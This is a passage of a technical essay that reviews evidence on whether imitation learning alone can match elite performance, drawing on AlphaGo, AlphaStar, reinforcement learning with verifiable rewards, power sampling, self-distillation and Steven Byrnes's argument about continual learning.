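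| Crazy Stone, an earlier program ranked 6 dan | 1929 |
| Imitation networks with search | 2416 |
| Full AlphaGo on one machine | 2890 |
| Fan Hui, European champion | 2908 |

One amateur rank is about 230 points on this scale, so the imitation network was nearly two ranks below Crazy Stone. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang et al., 2021) puts the network at about 3 dan. By either estimate, it was roughly two or three ranks below the weakest people it had learned from. It may have been weaker than 3 dan, since it won only 55% of its games against a program ranked 2 dan.

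The team then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for each win and a penalty for each loss. After one day and about 1.28 million games, it beat the original more than 80% of the time, a gain of about one rank.

Search added much more, about 900 rating points, without any reward optimisation in training. Before each move, the program explored continuations that the imitation network considered likely. A faster, cruder imitation network played each of them out to the end of the game, and the rules of Go determined the winner. The main imitation network had evidently learned which moves were worth considering, but couldn't reliably choose the best one in a single step. Allie showed the same pattern in chess, where search closed the gap to players rated 2500.

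A program that searches like this is no longer a pure imitator, because it picks moves by whether they win. It can play moves that none of its demonstrators would have chosen, so it loses some of the safety of copying them.

The finished program still used the imitation network to suggest moves for its search. Silver and colleagues tried the reinforcement-learning network in that role, but the imitation network worked better, even though it was the weaker player. They think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became superhuman, as Yin and colleagues recount.

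### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each sees only what is near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there are about $10^{26}$ possible actions at every step. Their program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate players rated above 3500, the top 22%, from 971,000 replays, which record every command. The team trained a separate network for each of the game's three races (the sides a player can choose), then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6200.

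On the official ladder, where AlphaStar played people under an anonymous account, the three imitators had an average rating of 3,699. This was higher than 84% of players, but only about 200 points above the minimum rating for the training data. Going by these percentages, nearly three-quarters of the players good enough to be in the data were better than the imitators. The last stage of training used wins by players rated at least 2,500 points higher than the imitators, who would have beaten them in practically every game.

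After 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on the race it played, which put it above 99.8% of players. But reinforcement learning alone would probably have failed. Random commands are very unlikely to build an air force and then use it well, so a program that starts with them rarely learns that the strategy works.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data helped in a simplified version of the experiment, with one map and one race.

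| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitator | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1540 |

Optimising the imitator freely added only 84 points. Most of the gain came when the program also had to stay close to human play, so the human data did more than give it a good starting point.

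### Which games and moves to copy

Most actions in a StarCraft replay are routine, and an imitator that gives every action equal weight learns mainly from those. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller project at the Chinese company Tencent that weighted actions differently. The team sampled waiting a fifth as often as it occurred, a common all-purpose command a quarter as often, and commands that appeared less than once per game up to ten times as often. This raised the imitator's win rate against a built-in computer opponent from 68% to 85%. Fine-tuning on 1,500 replays in which at least one player was rated above 6200 raised it to 90%.

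The reweighting gave rare actions more influence on training, because they otherwise have little effect on the average loss. It didn't use any information about who was good at the game. A developer could try the same with research by giving more weight to passages where someone chooses or abandons a method, but would first have to find those passages.

Beating the built-in opponent is a weak test of skill, however. One version of AlphaStar trained by imitation beat it in 96% of games but had a ladder rating of only 3,607. Han and colleagues then trained their agent by reinforcement learning for 57 days, after which it beat two players from Grandmaster, the game's top league, 7–0 and 4–1.

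Another option is to train only on the best players. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tried this in *AlphaStar Unplugged* with a larger set of 1.4 million games, again by players in the top 22%. Each game gave two records, one from each player's side.

| Training data | Records | Wins against a built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
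| Players above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Players above 3500, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on the best players' games made the imitator much worse, probably because there were too few of them. Games by players rated above 6000 made up 2.3% of the records. In a separate test, training on a tenth of all the records worked nearly as well as training on the full set, but smaller samples did significantly worse. Training on everyone's games and then fine-tuning on the elite players' games worked best. This fits the evidence from personal chess models and suggests that a model imitating elite researchers would also need to learn from ordinary ones.

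### Asking for a high rating or a win

Mathieu and colleagues trained their imitator with each player's rating as an input, then set the rating to its highest value when the imitator played. They still describe the result as "a smoothed version of all the policies that generated the dataset". Fine-tuning on games won by elite players added about 100 rating points, so the network had not learned everything it could from the best players through the rating input alone.

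They also tried return conditioning, in which the network is conditioned on winning the game. It played no better than with plain imitation, and the conditioning seemed to have no effect. They attribute this to two weaknesses of the method that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had identified: it is unreliable when outcomes depend on chance, which here comes mostly from the opponent, and it can't combine the good parts of different games.

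This signal will probably also help little because the ladder matches players of similar strength, so about half of the records at every skill level are wins. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a label that applies to half the data can at most double the probability of anything. The label is also a weak indicator of ability, because the winner of a game between two weak players would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

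### Learning from results without playing

Offline reinforcement learning uses the results of recorded games but doesn't let the program play new ones during training. It is a form of reward optimisation, but every action it learns from is one that a person took. In one of the methods that worked, called offline actor-critic, the team first trained a network to predict the eventual result from any point in a human game. If $V(s_t)$ is the predicted result at step $t$, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, then each recorded action gets the score

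$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the result if the game has just ended and zero otherwise, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later results. Starting from the imitator, training makes actions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. A good move in a lost game can therefore count in its favour, whereas return conditioning labels every move in that game as part of a loss.

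Three agents that used game results in this or a similar way won 90–93% of their games against an earlier AlphaStar imitator. But that imitator was a weak opponent that had to play all three races and had no fine-tuning, so the ratings give a fairer comparison.

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Earlier imitator, all races | 1171 |
| New imitator, all races | 1380 |
| New imitator, all races, fine-tuned | 1485 |
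| Earlier imitators, one per race, fine-tuned | 1545 |
| Three offline agents, all races | 1548 to 1578 |
| Final AlphaStar, one network per race | 2968 |

The best offline agent was 93 points ahead of the fine-tuned imitator trained under the same rules, which corresponds to winning about 63% of their games. It was barely ahead of the fine-tuned imitators that each specialised in one race. This agent was itself an imitator that reinforcement learning had not changed, with search added during play.

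The final AlphaStar, which learned from the results of new games it played, was nearly 1,400 points stronger than any of them. It also used several orders of magnitude more computing power, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the new games. Still, most attempts to get more out of the recorded games failed. Several other offline methods did no better than imitation, and one never won a game. Even offline actor-critic got worse after a while if the team let its predictions follow the new agent instead of the human players.

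### Better teachers and more answers

How much a network learns depends on how many answers its teacher can supply. Silver and colleagues first trained the network that judged who was winning in the full version of AlphaGo on the human games. These games contained millions of positions but only 160,000 results. The network memorised the results, so its error was about twice as large on new positions (0.37) as on those it had trained on (0.19).

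The team then had the reinforcement-learning network play itself and took one position from each of 30 million games. With this training set, the errors were almost the same, at 0.234 and 0.226. A single evaluation by the new network was nearly as accurate as having the reinforcement-learning network play many games from the position to the end, and used 15,000 times less computation.

The network was still learning from recorded examples, but they came from a strong program that could produce as many as the network needed. Human experts can't produce that many. An elite researcher with 200 papers has about 200 results, many of which depend partly on luck.

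### What carries over to research

Under the earlier assumptions, elite researchers have written about three million papers, slightly more than the number of StarCraft records. But a replay contains every command in the game, while a paper leaves out most of the decisions behind it. AlphaStar's imitators had these complete records, including thousands of games by elite players, and were still far weaker than those players. If imitation has the same limits in research, better records of researchers at work would not be enough on their own to reproduce the ability of top experts.

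The methods that closed the gap in games are also harder to use in research. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning took 1.28 million games. If each game were a one-year research project, 1,000 laboratories would need almost 1,300 years to complete them all. Search also requires a way to predict what an action will lead to and a reliable test of whether the outcome is good, both of which Go's rules provide. Among the sciences, mathematics comes closest to meeting these requirements because a computer can check a formal proof, but no fixed rule determines which theorem is worth proving.

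In other ways, research may be easier for an imitator than games are. One blunder against a strong opponent can lose the game, but a researcher can often notice a mistake and correct it before publishing. A research project can also succeed after many failed attempts, whereas every loss lowers a player's rating. And a language model can write out and check its reasoning before answering, which might partly substitute for the search that AlphaGo used.

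The networks in these experiments were also small by current standards. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters, and it isn't clear how much a larger network would have helped. AlphaGo's larger imitation networks clearly played better than its smaller ones. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, halving the network's width lowered its win rate against the built-in opponent from 83% to 76%, but halving its depth lowered it by only one percentage point. Mathieu and colleagues chose the largest network that fitted in memory without slowing training much, so they didn't find the size at which the gains would end.

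## Does elite reasoning in language models need reward optimisation?

In StarCraft II, reinforcement learning took AlphaStar from the level of a good amateur to above 99.8% of players. Language models have also improved greatly at mathematics and programming since developers began using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability or mostly brings out what the base model already learned by imitation.

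### What a model can do with many attempts

The usual way to test this is to give the models more attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves each problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. If reinforcement learning creates new ability, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts the base model gets.

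Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning usually doesn't increase a model's reasoning capacity. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

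| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With enough attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly. To check for this, the team read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 out of 25. The programming results support the same conclusion, and passing a full set of software tests by guessing is nearly impossible. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four others.

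These results suggest that the models had already learned most of the ability through imitation, and that reward optimisation made it much easier to use. They only partly support a plan to copy researchers, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. A base model also may not be a pure copy of people, since its training text may include the output of reward-trained models, as the K2 Team's training text does.

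### Better answers without a reward

If the base model already has the ability, a better way of choosing among its answers might bring it out without any reward. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results. Low-temperature sampling does the same to the probabilities of one token at a time, which can produce different answers.

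Suppose a model starts 40% of its solutions with method A, which it always finishes in the same way, and 60% with method B, which it finishes in three equally likely ways. Squaring the probabilities of the first step favours B, by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions favours A, by 0.16 to 0.12, because each version of B has a probability of 20%. Power sampling therefore tends to avoid first steps that are likely but lead to many unlikely endings.

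There are too many possible answers to list, so the method approximates this distribution by revising a draft. It picks a random point in the draft, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities under the base model. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem.

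| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, sampling at a low temperature alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and power sampling achieved 87% of it. Neither method uses a verifier. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a version of power sampling that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

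But power sampling seems to help much less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter base model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling did no better than always choosing the most probable next token. The team limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling more often failed to reach a final answer within that limit.

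The same team then had the base model generate the text, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning but picked poor tokens at a few important points. If research is similar, an imitator might do nearly all of a project competently and still fail because of a few bad decisions.

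### Can longer training add something new?

Several newer experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than Yue and colleagues found. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable as training continued, so the overall pass@256 did not show the gains.

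*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found evidence for both sides. It examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from putting answers in the required format, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even with scoring that was lenient about format.

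The gains can also be larger outside mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16, although the base model might catch up if given more attempts.

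Most of these experiments can't show whether a solution was new or just very rare in the base model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a small artificial task where they could tell. They trained a network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, one rule at a time. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for reducing a long string to the right letter.

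On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens the network was allowed. Before reinforcement learning, it failed the two hardest groups of problems even with 1,024 attempts each. During reinforcement learning, it began to combine rules into valid shortcuts that were not in its training data, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and learned to solve hard problems within 16 attempts. However, the length limit was part of what made these problems hard, so the network had learned a shorter route to answers that its original rules could already reach.

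Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the network to imitate its own successful attempts. The network improved faster at first, but then stopped improving. An attempt can succeed despite containing a mistake, and imitation copies the mistake too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it can discourage steps more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. A model trained on published papers would have a similar problem, since papers leave out most failed attempts.

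### Coverage

Whether an imitator needs reward optimisation depends largely on coverage, the probability it gives to good outputs. If a correct proof turns up in 1% of attempts, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding it. But if a proof requires ten decisions and the imitator gets each right one time in ten, a correct proof turns up about once in ten billion attempts. If someone could check each decision separately, about 100 tries in total would be enough.

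Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain. A common method gives each attempt $i$ in a group the training signal

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every signal is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. With eight attempts at a problem that the model solves once in 10,000, this happens more than 99.9% of the time.

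*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it in about 3.5% of attempts learned to do so reliably, but one that produced it in about 0.5% never did. The paper also reports that models can learn behaviour they almost never produce if the reward gives credit for getting closer. For a mathematics problem, the reward gave credit for five parts of the known solution. Nobody could list such parts for an unsolved problem without already knowing a good deal about the solution.

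A base model's coverage comes from next-token prediction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure what it misses with

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of outputs one wants to reproduce and $\hat\pi$ is the model's. The formula gives the share of wanted outputs that the model produces at least $N$ times too rarely, so lower values are better. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the best of about $N$ attempts works well when this share is small.

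In theory, next-token prediction lowers the share of outputs that a model misses faster than it lowers the cross-entropy, so a model may cover its data well even if its average loss looks poor. The proof assumes that the model can match the data exactly. It also concerns the data as a whole, which is a serious limitation if the goal is to copy elite researchers. If good answers make up a tenth of the data, a model that misses a share $\varepsilon$ of all outputs could miss up to $10\varepsilon$ of the good ones. If they make up a thousandth, it could miss up to $1{,}000\varepsilon$, so a model that missed only one output in 1,000 could miss everything written by the best researchers.

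### Copying a stronger model

Imitation can improve coverage if the demonstrator is better than the people who wrote the original training text. In 2023, experiments suggested that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its ability. By 2025, developers were getting far better results by fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the long step-by-step work that some models write before they answer. In some cases, about a thousand examples were enough.

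Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every number of attempts they tested. Imitation had apparently taught it to solve problems that the base model practically could not.

Cai and colleagues chose about 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability from those it solved only after many attempts or not at all in 256. They trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to these problems, then trained it with reinforcement learning. After three rounds of both steps, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. Reinforcement learning without the demonstrations lowered it by 0.5 points.

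A model is unlikely to learn much mathematics from 20 or even a thousand solutions. It probably learns from them how to use the mathematics it already has, for instance by checking its work or trying another approach when it gets stuck. If so, small sets of examples will work only where the base model already has most of the necessary skills.

These successes show that imitation can pass on strong reasoning, but not that imitation can create it. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so a model trained to imitate R1 is copying ability that reward optimisation helped to produce. R1 is also an unusually easy expert to copy, because it writes out much of its working and can supply as many examples as a developer wants, on any chosen problem. To test the original proposal, a developer would need similar traces from exceptional people.

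### Practising with a demonstration

Fine-tuning on demonstrations has another weakness. The model learns what an expert does next after the expert's own steps, but when it works alone it must continue from its own steps, including its mistakes. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, address this by having a model practise under the guidance of a better-informed copy of itself:

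1. The copy that acts as the student receives a problem and writes an answer.
2. The copy that acts as the teacher receives the same problem along with an expert's demonstration.
3. At each point in the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.

Nobody scores the answer. The method is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward,

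$$r(y,x,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x,c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the demonstration, $y$ is the student's answer to problem $x$, and $\pi_k$ is the current student. The reward is high when seeing the demonstration makes the answer more probable, whether or not the answer is correct. The method therefore still counts as imitation learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical questions that came with answers but no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, apparently because the model copied the short answers and reasoned less. Self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. This could be useful for learning from scientific papers, which also leave out most of the thinking behind them. In other tests, self-distillation improved pass@k for every $k$ up to 128, so it did more than make the model's usual answers more frequent.

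However, the starting models had not been trained by imitation alone, and the tasks were far easier than elite research. The method also depends on the teacher model understanding the demonstration. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. A demonstration of exceptional research might be too hard for any current model to learn from in this way. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty getting a model to reason at length if it didn't already, which reinforcement learning can do.

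### Where imitation ends

Many of these methods combine copying with some kind of score. The table shows where the score comes in.

| Method | Where a score for outcomes comes in |
|---|---|
| Power sampling | Nowhere |
| Self-distillation from human demonstrations | Nowhere |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces | In DeepSeek's training of R1 |
| Choosing the best of $n$ attempts | Each time someone uses the model |
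| Imitating the model's own successes | In choosing what to imitate |
| Reinforcement learning | Throughout training |

Best-of-$n$ selection leaves the model itself unchanged, and there is a limit to how far it can move the outputs. Suppose a verifier ranks all possible outputs, and let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that a given output beats. For a single attempt, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$ attempts, the density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the distance from the original distribution is

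$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 10{,}000$, this is about 8.2 nats, and ties between outputs can only reduce it. Conditioning on a signal that marks exactly the top 1 in 10,000 outputs would move the distribution by 9.2 nats. Best-of-$n$ moves it slightly less because the best of 10,000 attempts often falls outside that top fraction.

The density never exceeds $n$, so selection can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely. As with conditioning, this limits the added safety risk as well as the benefit, even if the verifier ranks a catastrophic output highest.

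Reinforcement learning can have a similar limit if developers penalise the model for moving away from the original distribution $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a model that was right 1% of the time would be right 99.6% of the time. As $\beta$ shrinks, the result approaches the original distribution conditioned on success, as if the model were imitating its demonstrators only when they got the answer right.

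This describes an ideal that real training may not reach, because the reward can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Developers can also remove the limit by leaving out the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did when they compared training methods. Reward optimisation can then make an output common even if almost no demonstrator would have produced it, which is the outcome that the safety argument for imitation is meant to rule out.

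### When nobody can check the answer

No method that works without a reward score has come close to elite research. Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on some tests, but not on AIME, and only with small models. The most impressive mathematical results of 2026 don't show whether reward optimisation is necessary, because leading commercial models are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. A company could find out how much imitation contributed by giving its base model thousands of attempts at each of the same problems and checking the answers with a verifier.

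Much of research has no such verifier. For example, no program can reliably tell whether a new approach to AI safety is promising. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes scoring how AI agents investigate a question instead of whether they reach the right conclusion. Human graders would look at how the agents respond to evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties. To reduce bias, the graders would use questions they have no strong opinions about. The hope is that good habits learned on easy questions carry over to questions that nobody can grade.

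The post suggests imitation as a baseline. Developers would train agents to predict what the most reasonable people from many ideological backgrounds would do, then let the agents research and debate for a long time. The author argues that trusting faithful copies would be at least as good as trusting the people themselves. But this assumes developers can make faithful copies, and one commenter replied that anyone who could would already have more or less solved the alignment problem.

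Another objection in the comments is that graders may miss subtle errors in language models' plausible-looking mathematics and code. The commenter found that detecting and fixing such errors can take longer than doing the work from scratch. Rewarding work that looks careful could make them harder to find. As a check, the post suggests withholding everything written after 2020 from the training data and testing whether the agents rediscover key results from later years. Developers could run the same test on a model trained only by imitation.

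## Can an imitator copy years of learning?

A researcher who spends ten years on a problem comes to think about it differently. They develop new concepts, and some things that once made no sense to them become obvious. A copy of the researcher made at the start would have to change in a similar way to do the same work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a model trained by imitation can't change in this way, however well it copies the person as they were.

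### Copying Joe and copying how Joe grows

Byrnes begins with programs that clearly do keep learning, such as the deep Q-network, which in 2013 learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. The network has weights $\theta$, which determine its moves, and a rule $U$ that changes them after each experience $e$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + U(\theta_t, e_t)$$

The longer it runs, the better it plays, and later lessons build on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks human brains learn in broadly this way too.

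Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each move a Q-network makes in its first million steps of learning the game Breakout, starting from random play. They then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes thinks it is easy to copy a learner as it was at a particular moment. But he predicts that the frozen transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies it had never seen, as the Q-network might if it kept running.

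To keep up, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing each token. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a transformer's number of layers limits how many learning updates it can carry out in one pass. At one update per layer, a 100-layer network could carry out 100 updates before choosing a move, compared with the Q-network's millions. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few updates, and so can perhaps imitate what a person learns in a minute.

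An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power wouldn't have this problem. It could consider every possible program, discover that the Q-network's own learning rule best explains the moves, and run that rule. Training a transformer only searches among transformers with fixed weights. Byrnes says that searching among learning rules takes so much computing power that even ambitious attempts have chosen only about 100 bits of the rule, far less than a whole learning algorithm requires. He argues that if developers ran the right rule directly, they would no longer be doing imitation learning.

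Byrnes applies the same distinction to a typical person called Joe. Language models are good at imitating Joe as he is today. They are also good at imitating Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, presumably because many people who know it have written about it. But Byrnes doesn't think they can imitate the month of study itself in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

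### Can notes replace learning?

Several readers replied that a model doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token goes back in at the first layer, so the model can write down a conclusion reached in its last layer and start from there on the next pass. Over 10,000 tokens, a 100-layer model can perform up to a million steps in sequence. It can also write notes for later use, such as where to look first when a certain bug comes back.

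One of these readers added that a model keeps the activations from text it has already read and can use them when processing later tokens. If the model had written a good explanation of a new concept, the stored activations could have much the same effect as changed weights.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window, which holds the text it can see while it works. He strongly predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the textbooks and would be unable to extend the subject.

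His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. Each time the model writes a token, it has to go from knowing no linear algebra to understanding eigenvectors in a single pass through its layers. Its own notes don't help, because they are more text that it has to understand from scratch. A human student can use her notes because months of study have changed her brain. The same notes would have helped her very little before she started.

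The disagreement is about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass. The reader who had raised the point about stored activations thought a near-future model might learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one didn't work. But this reader expected the model to learn that skill through reinforcement learning, so the reply gives less support to relying on imitation alone. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has tried the linear algebra experiment.

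Another reply was that much research may not need new concepts. Machine learning, for example, already has well-developed ideas that models learn in training, and plenty of progress could come from combining them. Byrnes similarly argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of reading day and night, could complete an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new.

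His objection therefore matters most for research that has to build new concepts on other new concepts. No one knows whether the unsolved problems in AI safety are of this kind. If they are, an imitator could match the ability an elite researcher had when copied and still fail at the work developers wanted it to do.

### Watching a program learn

In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation, an attempt to do what Byrnes says can't be done. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents improving at many simple tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from a history long enough to show the agent getting better. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved over repeated attempts at tasks not in its training data.

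Byrnes thinks this result is misleading, and critics of the method say the new tasks were too simple and too similar to the old ones. A transformer that has already learned which solutions tend to work only has to identify which one applies. Byrnes compares this to a player who beats a video game boss in two tries after watching a friend take 20. The player learned how to beat that boss by watching, but didn't learn how to learn.

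He proposes recording the agent only until well before it reaches its best play, training the imitator on that partial record, and checking whether it goes on to surpass the best play in the record. He found no such result in the papers he had read. A reader who defended the method pointed to a graph in which an imitator outperformed its teacher, but later agreed that the imitator had probably also trained on better play not shown in the graph.

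Another reader did get a small network to keep learning past the end of its training examples. It imitated a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and it kept learning successfully up to the 100th step, though the examples covered only 50. Unlike a transformer, this network carries an internal state forward from step to step. The algorithm needs little more than a count and an average for each machine, which fit easily into that state. Byrnes concedes that a network with a large enough state could in principle imitate a learner with a billion weights, but he doesn't believe training would ever produce such a network in practice.

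### Putting new text into the weights

Developers could instead keep updating the model's weights as it works. EntiGraph and self-distillation require a separate training run for this, but newer methods are faster. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce an adapter that lets the main model use the document's contents without rereading it. SEAL, from MIT, has a model write its own training examples from new material. Cursor, which makes programming software, has updated its model as often as every five hours, using reinforcement learning on data from its users.

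These systems show that frequent changes to the weights are practical, but training on new material can damage what a model already knows. Byrnes doesn't count methods like Doc-to-LoRA as the kind of learning he means. A document can teach a model existing ideas, but a researcher building a new field has no such document to learn from. The model would have to write it, and it couldn't learn from next-token prediction alone which of its new ideas were right. Training on its own notes could make it more confident in its mistakes.

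Byrnes doubts that language models working alone could invent useful concepts and train themselves to use them. One reader disagreed, citing a new system that had done well in mathematics. Byrnes replied that the system had a program to check its proofs, whereas human mathematicians made progress for centuries without one.

### Models that know nothing after 1930

Training a model only on old text could test whether it can make discoveries that the people it imitates had not made. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

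An ordinary model can't take this test because it has read about the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI on three historical cases and two invented ones, asking which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the cases used real names, but in only 48% when every name was disguised, which is about chance. Even in disguise, it always got one case right, Einstein's account of relativistic mass against Lorentz's aether. Five cases are too few to say much about models in general, but the drop shows that recall can easily be mistaken for judgement.

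Levine and colleagues built talkie, a model trained on English text published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built another, TypewriterLM, whose training text ends a year before the First World War, and tested both models in *A Language Model from 1913*. For the history questions, they used versions trained to follow instructions, and another AI model judged whether the answers added correct information about each event.

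| | talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of training text | 1930 | 1913 |
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 260 billion | 54 billion |
| Harder school science questions answered correctly | 35.6% | 27.9% |
| Events before the cut-off it could explain | 53.3% | 20.3% |
| Events after the cut-off it could explain | 0.9% | 0.6% |

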